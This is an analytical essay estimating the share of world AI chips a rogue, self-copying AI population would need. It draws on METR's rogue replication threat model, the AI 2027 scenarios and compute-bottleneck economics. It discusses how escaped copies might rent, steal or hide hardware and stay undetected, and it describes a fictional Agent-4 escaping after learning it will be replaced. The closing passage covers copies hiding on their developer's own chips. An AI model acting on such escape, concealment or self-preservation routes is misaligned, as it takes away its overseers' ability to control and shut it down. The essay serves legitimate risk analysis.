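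By these figures, an agent on a top model needs between 11 and 57 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s was about 0.04 H100e per agent, so a copy of a top model would need between 0.5 and 2.5 H100e. A million copies would take 2.5% to 12% of the reference stock. This range is a better guide than the Kimi figures to the hardware an escaped frontier model would need, but it is rough because the two estimates may assume different contexts and speeds.

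The share of the world's chips a rogue population needs rises almost in proportion to the speed of its copies, as long as many copies share each rack. A rack produces about the same total whether 4,000 copies write 100 tokens a second or 40,000 write 10. At very high speeds, the number of chips needed per copy rises faster than the speed, because fewer copies can share each pass over the weights. Epoch AI set its minimum of 35 tokens a second because human users dislike waiting, so rogue copies working alone could run more slowly. Slower copies do less work, however, so running ten times as many at a tenth of the speed would gain the population little except the ability to work on more tasks at once.

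The fifth row is based on copies working around the clock, so 240,000 of them are enough to match the working hours of a million employees. This compares only hours, and Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of their work varies.

Scattered hardware can most increase the share of the chip stock that a rogue AI population needs. A population that hides in many places may have to use single servers instead of 72-chip racks. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 in such a rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, although the two chips use the same silicon. The loss is larger on older chips. Based on Nvidia's AA-AgentPerf results, a million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 3.6% of the reference stock on H200s, compared with 0.2% on GB300s.

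The last row is the extreme case, in which eight H100s hold a full set of Kimi K2.6's weights and run a single copy. That copy could run fairly fast, because the chips read only the weights each token uses. But all the weights still take up memory, so a million separate copies would need eight million H100s. With ten copies on each group of eight chips, the share falls to 4%. A scattered population therefore has a strong reason to run many copies at each site, and the test by WEKA and Nebius shows that a single modern server can hold hundreds of sessions.

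Several of these changes could apply at once, and their effects multiply. A million copies of a model that needs four times as much hardware, running at 100 tokens a second with 128,000-token prompts, would take 32% of the stock even on the newest racks. A million copies of Kimi K2.6 running at 10 tokens a second with short prompts would take 0.02%.

### Why H100e misstates inference capacity

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which covers the memory and chip-to-chip links that the H100e leaves out. The index uses a fixed workload and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300-equivalents. By this measure, one GB300 matches about 25 H100s on agentic work, ten times as many as its H100e rating implies. The GB300 has a similar lead over the H200 in the AA-AgentPerf test, and NVIDIA credits that lead to the links that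 join 72 chips into one group.

A hosting share in H100e can therefore differ a lot from the share of the world's capacity to run models. With 25,000-token prompts, a million copies take 0.23% of the reference stock but 0.58% of the output of the GB200 and GB300 racks. If the other 12 million H100e in the stock were all H100s, they would match the output of only 480,000 GB300s and add about 14% to the racks' capacity, so the million copies would use about 0.5% of the world's inference capacity. The rest of the stock also includes TPUs and other recent chips that run models better than H100s do, so the share is probably between 0.2% and 0.5%. For 128,000-token prompts, the same calculation gives a share between 2.8% and 6%.

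This difference affects how hard it is to deny hardware to a rogue AI. A rogue population needs few chips if it gets the newest racks, but those are expensive, in demand and concentrated in large data centres. Older chips are probably easier to obtain unnoticed, but the population would need many more of them.

The gap between the two measures also widens over time. In the year that Li measured, the world's inference capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A population of fixed size that held 1% of both at the start would have held 0.22% of the inference capacity and 0.38% of the computing power at the end. If it had kept 1% of the inference capacity, it could have run 4.6 times as many copies by the end of the year.

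The May model projected slower growth, 3.4-fold a year, for an AI model of fixed size. It extrapolated annual growth of 3.4-fold in arithmetic capacity and 4.1-fold in memory speed, and the slower trend limits growth in the long run. Li's higher figure probably reflects the spread of 72-chip racks, which neither trend includes.

The memory trend is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying the number of each chip shipped by that chip's memory speed. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and the faster H200 together, so Epoch AI estimates when buyers switched from the H100 to the H200 by fitting a curve to six public data points.

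### How much of the capacity is in demand

Google said in spring 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, probably counting both input and output. If its models process eight input tokens for each output token, they produce about 130 million output tokens a second. A million rogue copies producing 35 tokens a second each would produce 35 million, or about a quarter as much.

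The analysis group Exponential View put the world's total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. How much of the racks' capacity this would use depends on how many of those tokens are output:

| Prompt length | Share of capacity if most tokens are input | Share of capacity if all tokens are output |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 3% | 83% |
| 128,000 | 8% | 1,000% |

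The middle column assumes the same mix of input and output tokens as the model's requests. This is more realistic, because most of the tokens that providers count are probably input. On this assumption, Kimi K2.6 could have served all of the world's traffic in early 2026 with only a small fraction of the newest Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers might use. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. The world has about 30 million software engineers, of whom 47% used AI daily in mid-2025. If all the daily users consumed tokens as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. That is 3% to 67% of the racks' capacity with 25,000-token prompts, and 40% to 800% of their capacity with 128,000-token prompts.

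Low estimated use doesn't mean that chips are idle. Many closed models need more hardware per token than Kimi K2.6, developers use much of their computing power for training and research, and some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Demand also varies during the day. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, which suggests it has spare capacity for part of the day.

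Demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, according to figures from Google and Exponential View, roughly three times as fast as capacity grows in the May model. If this continues, a shortage is likely, and Epoch AI expects it to affect long-context work with large models first. Rogue copies doing such work would then compete with paying customers for chips, and the price of renting hardware would rise. But the growth figures combine tokens from small and large models, and more efficient models could serve much of the demand with less hardware.

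Li and Bye raise the opposite possibility, a surplus of agents. If a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. That would pay for 19% to 38% of that fifth. Prices would then have to fall, or some chips would have no paying customers. Either outcome would make it easier for a rogue population to find hardware.

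## METR's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and whether a small share is enough

A rogue population that needs little hardware may be too small to do much. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in November 2024, suggests 10,000 H100e as the threshold at which a population becomes dangerous. That is 0.05% of the reference stock.

People who worry about rogue AIs disagree about whether such a small share would be enough. Some think a population of this size could do great harm, or grow until nobody could remove it. Others think the AIs running on the rest of the world's chips would overwhelm it.

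### METR's argument

METR's report measures a rogue population in human-equivalents, meaning the number of people whose work the copies could do. This can differ a lot from the number of copies. An agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, but ten agents that keep making mistakes may get less done than one person.

METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying to thousands or even millions of human-equivalents. The agents might rent, buy or steal their hardware, and METR didn't think any of these routes was reliably blocked. This is a weaker claim than a forecast, because several uncertain obstacles together might still stop the growth.

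METR's researchers disagreed about whether relatively weak agents would ever reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. The answer matters because weak agents will probably be able to copy themselves before strong ones exist.

In June 2024, METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk wrote on an online forum that staying in operation would be challenging for a rogue AI in many respects but wouldn't take superhuman ability. He concluded that, for testing purposes, a model's clear inability to protect its own operations from being shut down is fairly strong evidence that it poses no threat as an independent rogue. Such a model could still do damage inside the company that runs it.

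### The mark as a share of the stock

The same 10,000 H100e gives a different share for each count of the world's chips:

| Stock | Million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips only, as analysts counted them in early 2025 | 4 | 0.25% |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2024 | 6.7 | 0.15% |
| Reference stock (all AI chips sold by the end of 2025) | 20 | 0.05% |
| Projection for the end of 2026 | 49 | 0.02% |

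The first row leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and other companies, so the fall from 0.25% to 0.05% overstates how much the stock grew. The second and third rows count the same kinds of chips, and they show the share falling to a third of its earlier value in one year. If only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, METR's threshold was 0.06% to 0.08% of the working stock.

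10,000 H100e is about 56 of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, or 1.4% of the New Carlisle campus at the end of 2025. It would draw 13 to 16 megawatts. Renting it would have cost $114 million to $140 million a year at the long-contract prices of August 2025, or nearly $400 million at the rate Google agreed to pay SpaceX. At the higher price, a population at METR's threshold would spend about a hundredth per quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at nearly $10 billion.

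### How many copies 10,000 H100e could run

The following table uses the hardware needs calculated from Epoch AI's token estimates and from Nvidia's benchmark results:

| Model and hardware | H100e per copy | Copies on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on the newest racks, 25,000-token prompts | 0.047 | 213,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 on the newest racks, 128,000-token prompts | 0.56 | 18,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | 0.7 | 14,000 |
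| A top model of late 2026 | 0.5–2.5 | 4,000–20,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 with one copy for every eight H100s | 8 | 1,250 |

Wijk's rough calculation for a large model gives a similar result. He imagined a model with 10 terabytes of weights, split across 20 servers with eight H100s each, and guessed that it might process 15,000 tokens a second. If nearly all of those were output tokens, the 160 chips could run about 430 copies at 35 tokens a second each. That is 0.37 H100e per copy, or 27,000 copies on 10,000 H100e.

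Human-equivalents are harder to estimate because they depend on the quality of the work. Epoch AI's central estimate of about 0.07 H100e per digital worker gives 140,000 human-equivalents at METR's threshold, with a 90% range of about 8,000 to 6 million. The 4,000 to 20,000 copies of a top model could work as many hours as 17,000 to 84,000 full-time employees, though not necessarily with the same results.

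METR's phrase "thousands or millions" includes populations that would need less than its threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) and populations that would need more. At 0.07 H100e each, a thousand human-equivalents would need 70 H100e, less than half of one GB200 rack. A million would need 70,000 H100e, which is seven times the threshold and 0.35% of the reference stock. Matching the hours of a million employees with a top model would take between 0.6% and 3% of that stock.

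### Why a small share might be enough

Some aims require a fixed amount of work, no matter how many other AIs exist. If a thousand copies can break into a company's computers in a week, they can do so whether the world's chips run a million other copies or a billion. For such aims, the population needs a fixed amount of hardware, even if the world's stock grows. A larger stock may also make the chips easier to find.

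There is already evidence that a small number of copies can carry out a harmful act. Wijk reported for METR in 2026 that about 700 agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even at eight H100s per copy, 10,000 H100e would host 1,250 copies, nearly twice as many as joined that attack. However, those agents were running on OpenAI's chips and didn't have to find their own.

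A rogue AI would need even less hardware just to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that reliable replication alone could cause a permanent loss of control, because shutting down servers stops working once an AI can keep copying itself elsewhere. It says researchers worry about a "point of no return" after which people could not restore oversight. One running copy of Kimi K2.6 needs about eight H100s, or 0.00004% of the reference stock, and no chip policy could plausibly keep a rogue AI below that level.

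But permanent survival alone doesn't make a rogue AI population dangerous. A few copies that nobody can find might do very little, just as some computer viruses persist for years without causing a disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* links survival to danger through selection. Copies that are better at surviving and spreading become more common, so the population gradually becomes optimised for those traits instead of for human values.

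This step depends on growth, or at least on turnover. Copies that earn more than their hardware costs can pay for further copies, which can also earn money. Starting from eight H100s, a population would reach METR's threshold after a little more than ten doublings, and 5% of the reference stock after 17. The early doublings would use little extra electricity. The last few would each require tens or hundreds of thousands of H100e, giving sellers, banks and governments many more chances to notice.

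Wijk defended a moderate version of this view. He thought roughly human-level rogue AIs could be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort, and he noted that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks. But he expected that the world could limit the AIs' scale and keep them out of most of the GPU supply. He also expected their position to worsen over time as companies took more care over the production of newer and better chips.

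He also said he was not claiming that rogue AIs would get "5+% of all GPUs", or an amount competitive with a well-resourced legitimate organisation. Nor was he claiming that the skills needed to survive would be enough for a takeover, or that "somewhat dumb" agents copying themselves into a massive disaster should be a central concern.

Five percent of the reference stock is a million H100e, a hundred times METR's threshold. Wijk could therefore reject the 5% figure and still expect a rogue population large enough to meet the threshold. The population could do so with 0.05% of the stock, even if the world kept it from using the rest.

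### Why rogue copies might be outnumbered

The main objection in the 2024 discussion was that rogue AIs would have to compete from the fringes of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To remain relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models, with far less computing power. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would also have to deceive law enforcement. Meanwhile, people would be running millions of other copies on sensitive work, including AI research. The critic who raised this objection thought those copies, some of which might also be misaligned, were a greater danger than the ones in hiding.

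On this view, what a rogue population can achieve with a given amount of hardware depends on how much its opponents and competitors have. The five leading labs used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, 610 times METR's threshold of 10,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 480,000 H100e for inference in 2025, 48 times the threshold.

A rogue population at METR's threshold would have no realistic chance of keeping up with the leading developers by training its own models. At a third of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 2.4 years to repeat the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, and they couldn't run any copies of the AI in the meantime. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, the leading developers' latest run would by then be about 28 times as large. The population might, however, steal a newer model instead of training one.

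Outnumbering rogue AIs helps less with defence, because most AIs that work for people write code or answer questions and do nothing to catch rogue copies. If OpenAI had used 1% of its 2025 inference capacity for security work, that would have been 4,800 H100e, about half of METR's threshold. Other companies would have added to this, but the comparison suggests that a rogue population could be vastly outnumbered overall and still face few opponents at any one target. Attackers can also concentrate on a single weak organisation, while defenders have to protect all of them.

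Defenders have an advantage in quality if they can use the best models first. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Rogue copies of a downloadable model would face stronger opponents wherever defenders had adopted the closed ones. Defenders would lose this advantage if the rogue AI were an escaped leading model, or if the organisations under attack hadn't updated their systems. Polls by Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who experienced cyber incidents between June and September 2026. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary attacks over three months, but it is weak evidence about what a large rogue population could do.

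### Whether they could afford the chips

A second form of the relative argument concerns money. The 2026 essay *The Agentic Clusterfuck* describes a hypothetical open-source agent that can pay for its own computing and make a modest profit. People would then have a reason to start huge numbers of them, and some would have no legal or ethical restrictions. The essay puts the probability of something vaguely like this happening in the next few years at about 35%.

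A reader replied that the value of labour is relative. Even if the open-source model were the best in the world, independent copies of it would have to compete with copies that companies run. Companies get cheaper computing, storage and electricity because they buy in bulk, and they already have customers. Any firm could therefore start another AI worker for less than an independent copy has to spend to keep running. The reader extended the argument to crime, where cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could use the same advantages on a smaller scale.

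The price of computing power might also rise as models improve. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that an H100 able to run a true human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries. Patel says this is 15 times the current spot price, which implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour. At that price, a copy of a top model that needs 0.5 to 2.5 H100e would have to earn $23 to $114 a day to cover its rent. At Patel's higher price, it would have to earn $340 to $1,700 a day, and 10,000 H100e would cost $2.5 billion a year.

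Prices have already risen, though by much less. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and named demand from OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Patel expects the very high prices to be temporary.

A rogue population might survive high computing prices. Patel's price is high because the work is worth that much, so a copy that could do the same work might be able to pay it, but would lose the surplus. If competition pushes the price of computing up to the value of what a typical copy produces, an independent copy with higher costs makes a loss, and a population that depends on earnings shrinks. This argument applies most strongly to copies that sell ordinary services, and less to copies with a special source of income or an owner willing to subsidise them.

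It also doesn't apply to stolen computing power, which costs the thief nothing. High prices have an indirect effect there, because an owner losing $250,000 a year on an idle or hijacked chip has a strong reason to find out what it is doing.

One sceptic who returned to the debate in 2026 forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the world's AI inference capacity. He thought that a population could stay hidden only by limiting itself, and that defenders would always have far more resources. But 1% of the reference stock is 200,000 H100e, which is 20 times METR's threshold. A population's share of inference capacity can differ from its share of H100e, but not by a factor of 20. His limit would therefore still allow a population that METR considers dangerous, though not one that rivals the leading developers.

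### If the leading developers slow down

The relative argument assumes that legitimate developers keep advancing. Another participant in the 2024 discussion worried about rogue AIs mostly because people might want to stop or slow AI development, and rogue copies wouldn't comply. The copies could then overtake the labs.

The critic answered that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also cut rogue agents off from most of their hardware. His opponent agreed that this would reduce the risk but thought it might be considerably harder than slowing down the labs. The opponent guessed that having powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

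The threat from a rogue population depends heavily on its share of the stock. At METR's threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, repeating the largest training run of mid-2026 would take 2.4 years, so a pause of one or two years would end before the rogue population caught up. With 1% of the reference stock, the same run would take about six weeks. Both figures assume that all the chips are on one site with fast links between them, which a population in hiding would probably not have. Some improvements, such as light retraining, need much less hardware and could continue during a pause.

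A pause could also weaken the defence. If a government stopped companies from deploying their newest models as well as training them, organisations would have to protect themselves with older ones. The 2026 sceptic made an exception to his forecast for this case. A pause only on training would avoid much of the problem, because defenders could still use the best existing models.

### Absolute and relative needs

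The two sides are partly answering different questions, and the amounts of hardware involved are far apart:

| Aim | Kind of need | H100e | Share of the reference stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy of Kimi K2.6 running | Absolute | 8 | 0.00004% |
| Reach METR's mark | Absolute | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Repeat the largest training run of mid-2026 in 100 days | Absolute | 87,000 | 0.4% |
| Match SpaceXAI's computing power at the end of 2025 | Relative | 620,000 | 3% |
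| Match OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 | Relative | 1.74 million | 9% |

A share of the stock directly measures only relative strength. If a population needs a fixed amount of compute, the number of H100e matters, and the share indicates how hard it might be to find them or to notice that they are missing. METR's threshold of 10,000 H100e fell from 0.15% to 0.05% of all AI chips during 2025, but a population of that size didn't become less able to do harm. If anything, it became more able, because newer chips run more copies. The growth rates that Li found imply that an average H100e could run about 1.8 times as many copies after a year.

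Even when the computing a rogue population needs depends on how much others have, the world's whole chip stock is only a rough denominator, because the relevant share of it varies with what the population is doing. A population that tries to train better models competes with the computing developers use for research. One that sells services competes with commercial inference, and one that attacks computer systems faces the computing that defenders have assigned to security. Nobody has measured how much computing is assigned to security worldwide, although it may matter most for the kinds of harm a small population could do.

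The distinction also changes how much of the hardware owners would have to keep from a rogue population. To be sure of keeping it below METR's mark, they would have to deny it 99.95% of the reference stock, while keeping it smaller than OpenAI was at the end of 2025 would take only 91%. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the stock then, according to Epoch AI, so even perfect security at all five would leave 5.8 million H100e elsewhere. Other customers already use most of those chips, but if a rogue population got hold of 1% of them, it would have 58,000 H100e, almost six times METR's mark and a thirtieth of what OpenAI used.

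## The AI 2027 scenarios and the hardware they assume

AI 2027 is a near-future scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models take over its research during 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed and have begun to work against the company.

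The AI 2027 *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many AI chips the world would have, how many OpenBrain would use, and for what. By its estimates, the copies that do OpenBrain's research run on about 1% of the world's AI chips at the time. The experiments, training data and training runs that turn their ideas into better models use more than ten times as many chips.

### The predicted stock and the counts since

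Dean predicted a world stock of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, ten times the estimate for March 2025. The predicted growth of about 2.25-fold a year assumes that each year chips do 1.35 times as much arithmetic for their size and factories make 1.65 times as much chip area. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit the chip area. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, but predicted a smaller gain in chip area because newer chips are harder to make. Silicon wafers did not limit production, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023.

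Dean's H100e takes into account the precision of the numbers as well as the speed of the arithmetic. For most chips this gives nearly the same result as Epoch AI's definition, so the two series are comparable:

| End of year | Dean (million H100e) | Epoch AI's count, or a projection from it | Dean's figure relative to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 27% higher |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 10% lower |
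| 2026 | 40 | 49 (projected) | 18% lower |
| 2027 | 100 | 120 (projected) | 17% lower |

The forecast was therefore too high at first and has since been slightly low. Dean assumed that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023, while Epoch AI counts only 0.3 million, which explains nearly all of the gap in 2024. Dean then expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled. Compared with only the roughly 16 million H100e in operation, however, the 2025 forecast was a little high.

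Dean's forecast was further off on electricity. It gives 15 gigawatts for all AI data centres in 2025, while the reference stock would need about 25.

The prediction for the leading company was also close. Dean used OpenAI as the model for OpenBrain and gave it 9% of a stock of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, between July 2025 and February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Dean forecast computing spending of $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, but OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

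Dean expected the leading AI company to use 15% to 20% of the world's chips by the end of 2027. OpenAI's plans imply about 14.5 million H100e by then, close to the 15 million that Dean gave OpenBrain for the last quarter of that year. But the world's stock now looks likely to be larger than Dean forecast, so 14.5 million would be only about 12% of it.

Training runs have grown less than the hardware. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. Dean projected that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would finish in February 2026. The largest run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was an eighth of that size, but developers disclose so little about training that a larger one could have gone unnoticed.

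### How much hardware the AI researchers occupy

OpenBrain uses 6% of its chips to run AI researchers throughout 2027. The table shows Dean's figures for each quarter and the resulting hosting share:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | H100e | H100e per copy | Share of the reference stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 400,000 | 1.3 | 2% |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 600,000 | 1.5 | 3% |
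| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 800,000 | 1.6 | 4% |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 1 million | 1.7 | 5% |

The population's share of the chip stock Dean predicted for each date stays at about 1%, because 6% of the chips used by a company with 15% to 20% of the world's stock is roughly 1% of the total.

The project's figures for the number of copies don't quite agree. The scenario has 200,000 copies in March, 250,000 in June and 300,000 in September, while Dean's summary gives about a million for the end of the year. If the hardware is the same, these figures imply between 1 and 2.7 H100e per copy.

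Each copy needs this much hardware mainly because it runs so fast. Dean calculated the trade-off between speed and hardware per copy for a hypothetical chip that OpenBrain designs for itself, with the computing power of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200, and 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights fills 5 terabytes, and Dean reserved 1.8 for other purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes can hold the contexts of 440 copies, at 20,000 tokens each. To write one token for every copy, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes of weights and contexts, so at 720 terabytes a second each copy writes 45 tokens a second. Since 440 copies share the computing power of 100 H100s, each uses 0.23 H100e.

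At the other extreme, ten such chips share one set of weights and run only ten copies. Each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second but takes up 100 H100e. Running 30 times as fast takes 440 times as much hardware per copy. OpenBrain chooses a speed in between because it is in a hurry. A rogue population willing to work at 45 tokens a second per copy could run nearly 1.8 million copies on the 400,000 H100e of the first quarter.

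The hypothetical chip also makes the hosting share smaller than it would be on Nvidia's B200, because the chip has about 2.3 times as much memory speed per H100e. On B200s with the same total memory speed, the first quarter's researchers would occupy about 900,000 H100e, or 4.5% of the reference stock instead of 2%.

### Experiments and training take far more

Dean's budget for the last quarter of 2027 divides OpenBrain's 15 million H100e as follows:

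| Use | Share of OpenBrain's computing | Million H100e | Share of the reference stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% | 5.3 | 26% |
| Producing training data with existing models | 22% | 3.3 | 17% |
| Training runs | 20% | 3.0 | 15% |
| Serving customers | 13% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Running the AI researchers | 6% | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Monitoring | 4% | 0.6 | 3% |

Experiments take almost six times as much hardware as the AI researchers who design them. Dean estimates that experiments took only 4% of the leading company's computing in 2024. Their share rises because AI researchers are easy to add, but ideas for better training methods still have to be tested by training models. If OpenBrain ran more researchers on the same chips, it would have less hardware for testing their ideas.

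Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) tried to estimate this effect in *Takeoff Forecast*. They imagined that everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, which would leave researchers with a thirtieth of the computing for each hour they worked. They guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing would get 40% as much done per hour, and those with a thirtieth would get about 22% as much done. Research would then go about seven times as fast as it does now (30 × 0.22).

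The 40% rests on little evidence. The median answer in an informal poll of six AI safety researchers was 60%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because they thought work at leading companies needs more computing power. They also estimated that an AI that only writes code would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only about fivefold, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

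In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4's 300,000 copies do a year's worth of thinking every week but speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments".

### Could more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Critics of fast self-improvement think the bottleneck could be much tighter than this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out their argument with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights for computing (C) and research labour (L), both measured relative to today, it is:

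**pace of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The number ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. If it is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of researchers using today's computing would speed up progress by a factor of 2⁵, or about 30. The more negative ρ is, the closer this maximum speedup comes to 1, where extra researchers add nothing.

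Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to limited data on wages and research computing. In their main model, labour replaces computing easily and there is no ceiling. In the other, which allows for the growing size of experiments at leading companies, labour can hardly replace computing at all.

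This disagreement matters a great deal for a rogue AI, which may have many copies but few chips. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing to serve its models and half for research and development, including training. Half of its year-end computing is about 870,000 H100e, or 4.4% of the reference stock. With unlimited researchers and ρ = −0.2, a rogue population could match OpenAI's pace with about a thirtieth of that, or 27,000 H100e (0.14%). If labour can't replace computing, it would need the full 870,000. In either case, it would need more chips to run the researchers.

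A rogue population could also need less hardware. The critical essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* refers to the rule that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. A reply to the essay accepts that computing could be a bottleneck, but suggests that better judgement and flawless execution could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same computing. A hundredfold gain would reduce the 870,000 H100e to 8,700, slightly below METR's threshold. However, the reply presents the gain as an impression, and no experiment has tested it.

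Recent economic work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, running models and training as three separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in experiments and training to future research.

A separate objection is that developers may not be able to add chips as fast as AI 2027 assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a lab's hardware adds a year to the lead time for the next expansion. Dean projects that the leading company's computing will grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, which would add about 1.6 years. OpenAI's fourfold growth in 2025 shows no sign of such a delay yet.

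### How sure the authors were

Dean described the estimates of chip production and ownership as uncertain but informed, and the estimate of how OpenBrain divides its computing as a best guess. The AI researchers' 1% share of the world's chips depends on that guess, which is the weakest part of the forecast. If OpenBrain used 12% of its chips to run the AI researchers instead of 6%, they would occupy 2% of the world's stock.

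*AI 2027* also warned that its uncertainty grows a lot after 2026. It said AI could plausibly take anywhere from a fifth of the scenario's time to five times as long to surpass people. Its team considered 2027 the most likely single year for such AI, but their median dates were later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Two months later, the group found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

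If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay would cut the AI researchers' hosting share to about a sixth.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

OpenBrain's copies all run on the company's own chips. The Rogue Replication Timeline, an alternative version of AI 2027 by another writer, adds AIs that escape and copy themselves across the internet, starting in mid-2026. They number about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, a planning post for the timeline, describes the early rogue AIs as not intelligent enough to be a major concern.

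The hardware they would need depends mostly on the model and the chips:

| Model and hardware | H100e per instance | Share of the reference stock for 100,000 | Share for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on the newest racks, 25,000-token prompts | 0.047 | 0.02% | 0.23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s | 0.7 | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| A top model of late 2026 | 0.5–2.5 | 0.25–1.2% | 2.5–12% |
| OpenBrain's AI researchers in early 2027 | 1.3 | 0.7% | 7% |
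| Kimi K2.6 with one copy for every eight H100s | 8 | 4% | 40% |

The first two rows fit the timeline best because its early rogue AIs are weaker than the leading models. In those rows, the November 2026 population would occupy between 0.02% and 0.36% of the reference stock, and the later population would occupy ten times as much. As shares of the stock projected for the end of 2026, these figures would be about 40% as large.

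The growth between the two dates is harder to explain than the size of either population. Running another 900,000 instances on H200s would take about 640,000 H100e within a few months, or 6% of the chip sales projected for the last quarter of 2026. The newest racks would reduce that to about 42,000 H100e, but they are the hardest to get unnoticed.

So far, the timeline's predictions about rogue AIs have not come true. As of early December 2026, no population of AIs was publicly known to be copying itself outside its developers' control, let alone one of 100,000. A hidden population is possible, but the timeline's early rogue AIs are clumsy and widely known, so the lack of reports is evidence against its prediction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not such a population, because they ran on OpenAI's own chips. Reaching a million rogue instances in early 2027 would now require much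 faster growth than the timeline assumed.

The timeline's larger threat comes in October 2027, when Agent-4 escapes after discovering that OpenBrain plans to replace it. In the original scenario, Agent-4 has no reason to leave because it can design its own successor on OpenBrain's hardware by staying. By Dean's figures, OpenBrain has 12 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027 and uses about 3.4 million of them for experiments. The experiments therefore use 17% of the reference stock, four times as much as the AI researchers themselves run on.

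According to the planning post, the escaped Agent-4 would keep a low profile to avoid provoking a response such as a global GPU shutdown, while developing its successor outside OpenBrain's data centres. These aims conflict unless Agent-4 can manage with far fewer experiments. It could probably hide a modest number of copies, but acquiring millions of H100e for research would make it one of the world's largest users of AI chips.

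## Rogue copies on a developer's own chips

A rogue population can also stay on the chips of the company that developed the model. The weights are already there, and the company pays for the hardware and electricity, so the copies don't have to buy, rent or steal chips. They only have to do their own work on machines that the company runs for other purposes.

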